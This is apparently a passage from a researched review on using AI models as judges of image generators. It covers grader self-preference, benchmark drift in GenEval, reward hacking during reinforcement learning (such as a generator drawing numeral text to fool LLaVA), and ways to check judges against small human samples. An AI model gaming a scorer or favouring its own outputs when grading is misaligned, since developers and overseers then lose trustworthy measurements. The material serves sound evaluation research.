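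*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) evaluates photographs to which generators added fog, rain, snow or darkness. GPT-4o's acceptance rates for OpenAI's edits were within one percentage point of the average across graders, and Gemini accepted Google's edits less often than average. This comparison doesn't adjust for how strict each grader is overall, so Gemini could still favor Google's edits if it is strict with edits from all generators.

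*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of self-preference. In that study, the same model explained a school problem, wrote code to draw the diagrams, and graded the result. On 20 problems, GPT-5 gave its own work 81.8%, while Gemini gave that work 61.2%. Gemini gave its own work 88.8%, and GPT-5 gave it 79.6%. GPT-5 ranked itself first of five models, but Gemini ranked GPT-5 last.

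Bi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's self-preference (9.2 points) is less than half of GPT-5's (20.6). But GPT-5 also gave the three other models about five points more than Gemini did. After adjusting for this difference, the gaps are about 16 points for GPT-5 and 14 for Gemini. Without human marks for the same work, nobody can tell how much of each gap is self-preference rather than a real difference in standards. A benchmark that includes models from the grader's own company should therefore add a grader from another company.

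### Criteria, warnings and mixed panels

Asking for a separate mark on each criterion reduced Gemini's misses on single images in FOCUS from 46% to 33%. A general rubric without separate marks did not reduce them. The improvement may be partly an artifact, because an image counts as missed only if every relevant mark stays the same, and several marks have more chances to change than one. Gemini's reactions to harmless changes rose almost as much, from 45% to 57%. Separate marks still help show what a grader objects to, but a person should check objections that decide a close result.

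Some graders are more reliable when told to check each input. Lee and colleagues told models to break the task into criteria, inspect the image and text separately, and combine the findings. The overall reliability score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically for grading.

Telling a grader to disregard superficial changes does very little to reduce its bias. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, a black border raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 10.1% with this warning and 10.4% without it. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the increase to 7.4%, but mostly because this prompt raised the scores of the unchanged images. The border added 0.13 points with either of these prompts, compared with 0.14 with the standard one. Cropping out added borders before grading would be more reliable.

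A panel of different models can reduce self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined GPT-4o with four open models, using weights fitted to human ratings of captions. The panel's self-preference score was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one set of captions and slightly less well on another. The benefit depends on which models are in the panel, since one with only GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B scored 1.31, worse than GPT-4o alone.

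A panel of graders doesn't remove errors that its members share. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter grader picked the best of 16 images for each prompt, and people found that many of the picks were wrong. Idefics3-8B, a grader of similar size from another family, also passed many of these wrong images. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times as large as the original grader, made the same kind of mistake. A unanimous panel can therefore still be wrong, and only a comparison with human labels would reveal the error.

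## How judges go out of date or get exploited, and how to check them

Testing a judge against human ratings shows how well it agrees with people only on the images tested. Later images may differ, because generators improve or because developers train them to raise that judge's score. The judge may then keep producing plausible scores that no longer match what people see.

### The GenEval audit

GenEval is a 2023 benchmark with 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog". It tests whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. An object detector finds and outlines the objects. CLIP then classifies each object's colour with the background masked out, and a program checks the objects' positions by comparing their bounding boxes. At release, GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of images, and on 91% of the images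 where the annotators all agreed.

Those images came from sources such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit with 23,226 annotations of images from eight generators. Three annotators judged each image, answering one question about prompt alignment and another about whether the objects were well formed, so that poor drawing would not count against alignment. Six of the generators also made images from more detailed rewrites of the prompts.

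| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | GenEval's score, rewritten prompts | People's score, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | | |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
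| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores differed from human scores by no more than about three points for the two oldest generators, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. On the original prompts, GenEval ranked Gemini third, while people ranked it first. With rewritten prompts, people scored the top four generators between 94.8 and 96.7, too close to rank them with 553 images each. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, which for recent generators may reflect only the judge's mistakes.

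Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to newer generators producing images that differ from the COCO photographs the detector was trained on, including images with unusual perspectives. Some of GenEval's rules also penalise correct images. If a suitcase is under a table, for example, their bounding boxes overlap so much that the position check is likely to fail. The detector also has trouble masking the background of objects with holes, which can cause CLIP to misjudge the objects' colour.

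The gap would have grown somewhat even if the detector had stayed equally accurate, because better generators produce more good images for it to reject wrongly and fewer bad ones for it to accept wrongly. A judge that always accepted 80% of good images and 19% of bad ones would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 45 points and Gemini about 76, almost exactly what GenEval gave them. The audit shows that GenEval's scores are misleading for current generators, but the scores alone don't prove that the detector handles newer images worse.

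Another experiment by the team gives better evidence of a real decline. They computed VQAScore with three vision models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, and measured the AUROC separately for each generator. With each vision model, the scores agreed well with people's judgments on images from generators older than the model, and less well on images from newer ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of good images, so the arithmetic above can't explain this drop, although newer generators' subtler mistakes might explain some of it. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less.

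### A second look at GenEval's rejections

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, present a system that checks each image against the prompt's requirements, then edits it or generates a new one until the requirements are met. GenEval rejected 227 of its images. When GPT-5.5 judged the same images, it accepted 190 of them (84%):

| What the prompt tested | Rejected by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
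| Matching colours to two objects | 90 | 75 |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 |
| Number of objects | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Presence of one or two objects | 19 | 19 |

Many of the disputed rejections were simple detection failures. GenEval missed a stop sign beside an orange donut, for example, and counted only two of three apples.

GPT-5.5's verdict is weaker evidence than the audit's human labels, because a single model may consistently accept certain faults. In Wang and colleagues' human check, GPT-5.6, a similar model, accepted about a third of the faulty cases. If GPT-5.5 did the same and accepted every good image, about 170 of the 227 images would be good, so most of GenEval's rejections would still be wrong. Only people could confirm how many. Mun and colleagues also checked only rejected images, so the 84% doesn't cover the bad images that GenEval accepts.

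*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open image generator, gives an example of how an outdated benchmark can mislead developers. One configuration scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the version the team considered stronger scored 0.85. The team saw a similar reversal on ImgEdit, which uses a multimodal model as the grader. Its editor scored 4.64 out of 5 and Nano Banana Pro scored 4.37, but Nano Banana Pro did better in the team's human evaluations on a range of real editing tasks. The team had no incentive to discredit a benchmark on which its own editor led, which makes the report more credible. Still, people's overall preferences also depend on beauty and realism, so a reversal on GenEval doesn't prove that its scores for objects and colours are wrong.

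### Training against a judge

When developers train a generator to raise a judge's score, every consistent mistake the judge makes becomes a way to score higher. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. LAFITE's training used CLIP, and its high CLIPScores are an early sign of the same problem.

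Kevin Black and colleagues reported a well-known case of a generator exploiting its judge in the 2023 paper that introduced DDPO, a method for training image generators by reinforcement learning. A judge scores the generator's images, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. The team asked for a given number of animals and used the vision-language model LLaVA to judge the results. The generator learned to draw text resembling the requested number instead of the right number of animals, and LLaVA gave those images high scores. Hwang and colleagues later found the same weakness when they wrote prompts onto images.

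Choosing the highest-scoring of several images is a milder form of exploitation. Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both vary equally. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best-scoring of 16 images will be about 2.5 above average in score but only about 1.25 above average in quality. Selection still helps, as it did when GPT-5 chose among eight images, but in this example the judge's score shows twice the real gain.

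A score can also rise without a clear gain in human preference, even when nobody trains on it or uses it to select images. EPIC's own checker doesn't use VQAScore, yet EPIC raised the average VQAScore on 200 prompts from 0.856 to 0.896. In a blind study, 25 volunteers compared EPIC's images with single images from the same generator. With ties counted as half, they preferred EPIC's images 54.1% of the time on alignment and 51.3% on visual quality. Neither result was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The 95% interval for alignment ran from 50.1% to 58.0%, so a small improvement remains possible.

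### What happens during reinforcement learning

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small open generator Janus-Pro with several judges in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. With HPS, a score trained on human preferences, colours became oversaturated, and HPS and aesthetic scores rose while scores for showing the right objects fell. With an object detector as the judge, the generator drew simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and its aesthetic scores fell. Every judge led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

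The judges do little to discourage such faults. Hong and colleagues tested them on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely above chance. ImageReward reached 68% with ties counted as half, while an older aesthetic score reached only 42%, meaning it scored the damaged image higher more often than the clean one. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

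Training against an imperfect judge can still help a weak generator. On WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge, training with HPS raised Janus-Pro's overall score from 0.28 to 0.36, along with its scores for consistency, realism and aesthetics. But an automated grader gave those scores, so they don't show that people would see the same improvement.

Stronger generators have more to lose. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes how a team at Arena trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 with either PickScore or a new preference-trained score, fitted to about five million Arena votes. When the team trained FLUX.2-dev on either score alone, that score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator to the original, using the best of five saved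 versions from each run:

| Judges used in training | FLUX.2-dev | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's score | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 33.4% |
| Arena's score and a checklist | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| PickScore and a checklist | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| Arena's score, a checklist and a check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 55.3% |
| PickScore, a checklist and a check for unwanted additions | 58.1% | 53.7% |

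Ideogram 4 lost almost three quarters of comparisons with its original version after training on Arena's score without the other checks, even though all its runs also rewarded correct lettering. The five million human votes behind the score therefore didn't make it safe to train against. Votes contain little information about rare requirements, and a generator can win many of them by making more attractive pictures. In an example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added an unrequested person and still scored highly.

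### Mixed judges, vetoes and pairwise rewards

Combining judges that check for different faults gave the best results in the table. The checklist tests whether the image contains what the prompt requires. The check for unwanted additions applies only to prompts that leave little room for invention, because applying it to every prompt produced plain images and lower win rates.

Mixing similar judges doesn't work as well as mixing different kinds. One comparison run trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with tests of objects and lettering in some stages. The trained model won only 29% of comparisons with the original model. All three main scores come from CLIP models, so they probably miss many of the same flaws.

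The Arena team also inspected 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. Some images contained garbled text that nobody had requested, and others were photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. The team trained another version with detectors for both exploits. If a detector found one, the image lost any positive reward from the preference-trained score, but avoiding the exploits added no reward. With Arena's score, this veto produced a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when images received a bonus for passing the detectors. The version without detectors reached 64.2%, so the experiment supports a veto over a bonus but doesn't show that the detectors were needed.

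Averaging the weights of the versions with and without detectors raised the win rate to 66.0%. In blind votes on Arena, this final version scored 69 points higher than the original FLUX.2-dev, which implies people would prefer it about 60% of the time. That is between Gemini's estimate (66%) and GPT-5.4's (57%). The votes are good evidence of a real gain, at least for Arena's users, whose earlier votes had also trained the judge.

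*Pref-GRPO* (2025) changes how training uses the scores. It reports that with HPSv2 as the judge, the score kept rising while images became severely oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160. The paper attributes part of the problem to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that generates a group of images for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 therefore have the same effect as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, even if the tiny differences in the first group are noise.

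Pref-GRPO instead compares the images in pairs and rewards each image for its share of wins. This kept training stable for longer. Computing wins from ordinary scores also helped, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on a better judge. But comparing images in pairs doesn't remove a judge's bias toward oversaturated ones.

Hong and colleagues added a judge that detects artifacts, which they made by tuning a prompt for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200 images. It scored the clean image higher in 80% of their test pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised the realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

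Stopping training early can avoid the worst results, though *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that it doesn't fix the cause. The team also has to notice when quality is falling, and the score used in training can't show this. They need a separate judge for regular checks and people to confirm the final result.

### Checking a judge with a small human sample

A team can check a pass-or-fail judge as follows:

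1. Draw images at random from those the judge has scored. Checking only the rejected ones would miss every bad image that it accepted.
2. Ask people the same question as the judge. If the judge assesses prompt alignment, ask about visual quality separately, as Kamath and colleagues did.
3. Hide the judge's verdicts and the generators' names.
4. Count how many good images the judge accepted and how many bad ones it rejected.

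Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 images, and people label a random sample of 240:

| People's label | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The judge accepts 90% of good images and rejects 70% of bad ones. If p is the true share of good images, the judge should pass 0.90p of the total correctly and 0.30(1 − p) wrongly. Setting the sum equal to 0.80 gives:

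p = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.60, or about 83%

The same error rates also shrink the measured differences between generators. If 60% of one generator's images are good and 90% of another's, this judge passes 66% and 84%. It overrates generators with fewer than 75% good images and underrates those with more, much as GenEval slightly overrated Stable Diffusion 2.1 and underrated Gemini.

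The corrected 83% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points, because both error rates come from small samples. The rejection rate is especially uncertain, since only 40 of the labelled images are bad. The formula is useless when the two rates add up to nearly 1, because the judge then passes good and bad images about equally often.

People's labels alone give a better estimate here. People passed 200 of the 240 images, also 83%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The formula is more useful when the team has deliberately labelled extra bad images, because the sample's share of good images then no longer matches the whole set's.

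For a random sample, the general method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines a few human labels with many automated ones:

estimate = people's pass rate in the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on all images − judge's pass rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain too many bad images, the judge will usually pass a smaller share of the sample than it passes overall, and the second term will raise the estimate. The basic method sets the weight w to 1, which gives no real improvement over human labels alone in this example because the judge makes too many mistakes. A later refinement chooses w from the data. Here the best value is about 0.5, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points. The method also works for average scores, and a biased judge doesn't bias the result as long as the sample is random.

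### Why each generator needs its own check

Error rates measured on one generator may not hold for another. Wang and colleagues' data show how much this can matter. Across ten generators, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 90% of good cases and rejected 65% of bad ones, close to the rates in the example. Applying those overall rates to individual generators gives poor results:

| Generator | People's pass rate | Gemini's pass rate | Gemini's rate after the shared correction |
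|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 104% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 87.5% | 82.5% | 86% |
| SDXL | 60.8% | 60.0% | 45% |

The correction helps for FLUX.2-dev, but it gives an impossible 104% for GPT-4o-1.5 and makes SDXL look much worse than it is. SDXL is the oldest and weakest of the three, so Gemini may detect its faults more easily and accept fewer of its bad images than the shared rates assume. Chance probably explains part of the error too, since each generator had only 120 cases.

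Training a generator against a judge makes the judge's old error rates even less reliable, because the generator learns to make the kinds of bad images that the judge accepts. A team should therefore label new images afterwards, even if it tested the judge on that generator before training.

### How many human labels are enough

Wang and colleagues recommend labelling 600 to 800 cases for their ten generators, or 3,000 to 4,000 individual judgments with five annotators per case. They base this on a test with random subsets of the 1,200 labelled cases. Rankings from 600 or more cases came close to the full human ranking, while rankings from some subsets of 100 to 200 cases had correlations with it below 0.4.

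The test is somewhat optimistic, because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. The budget suits generators that differ widely, because it allows only 60 to 80 cases per generator. At that size, a generator that passes 83% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. To reduce the margin to two points for the judge in the example, a team would need about 920 labelled images per generator with the weighted method, or about 1,330 with human labels alone.

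A team may not need five annotators per image to check simple requirements. Before labelling images for GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues found in a 200-case pilot that three annotators agreed completely on 91% of cases. They then used one annotator per image. When people agree this often, it is usually better to have 3,000 images judged once each than 600 images judged five times each.
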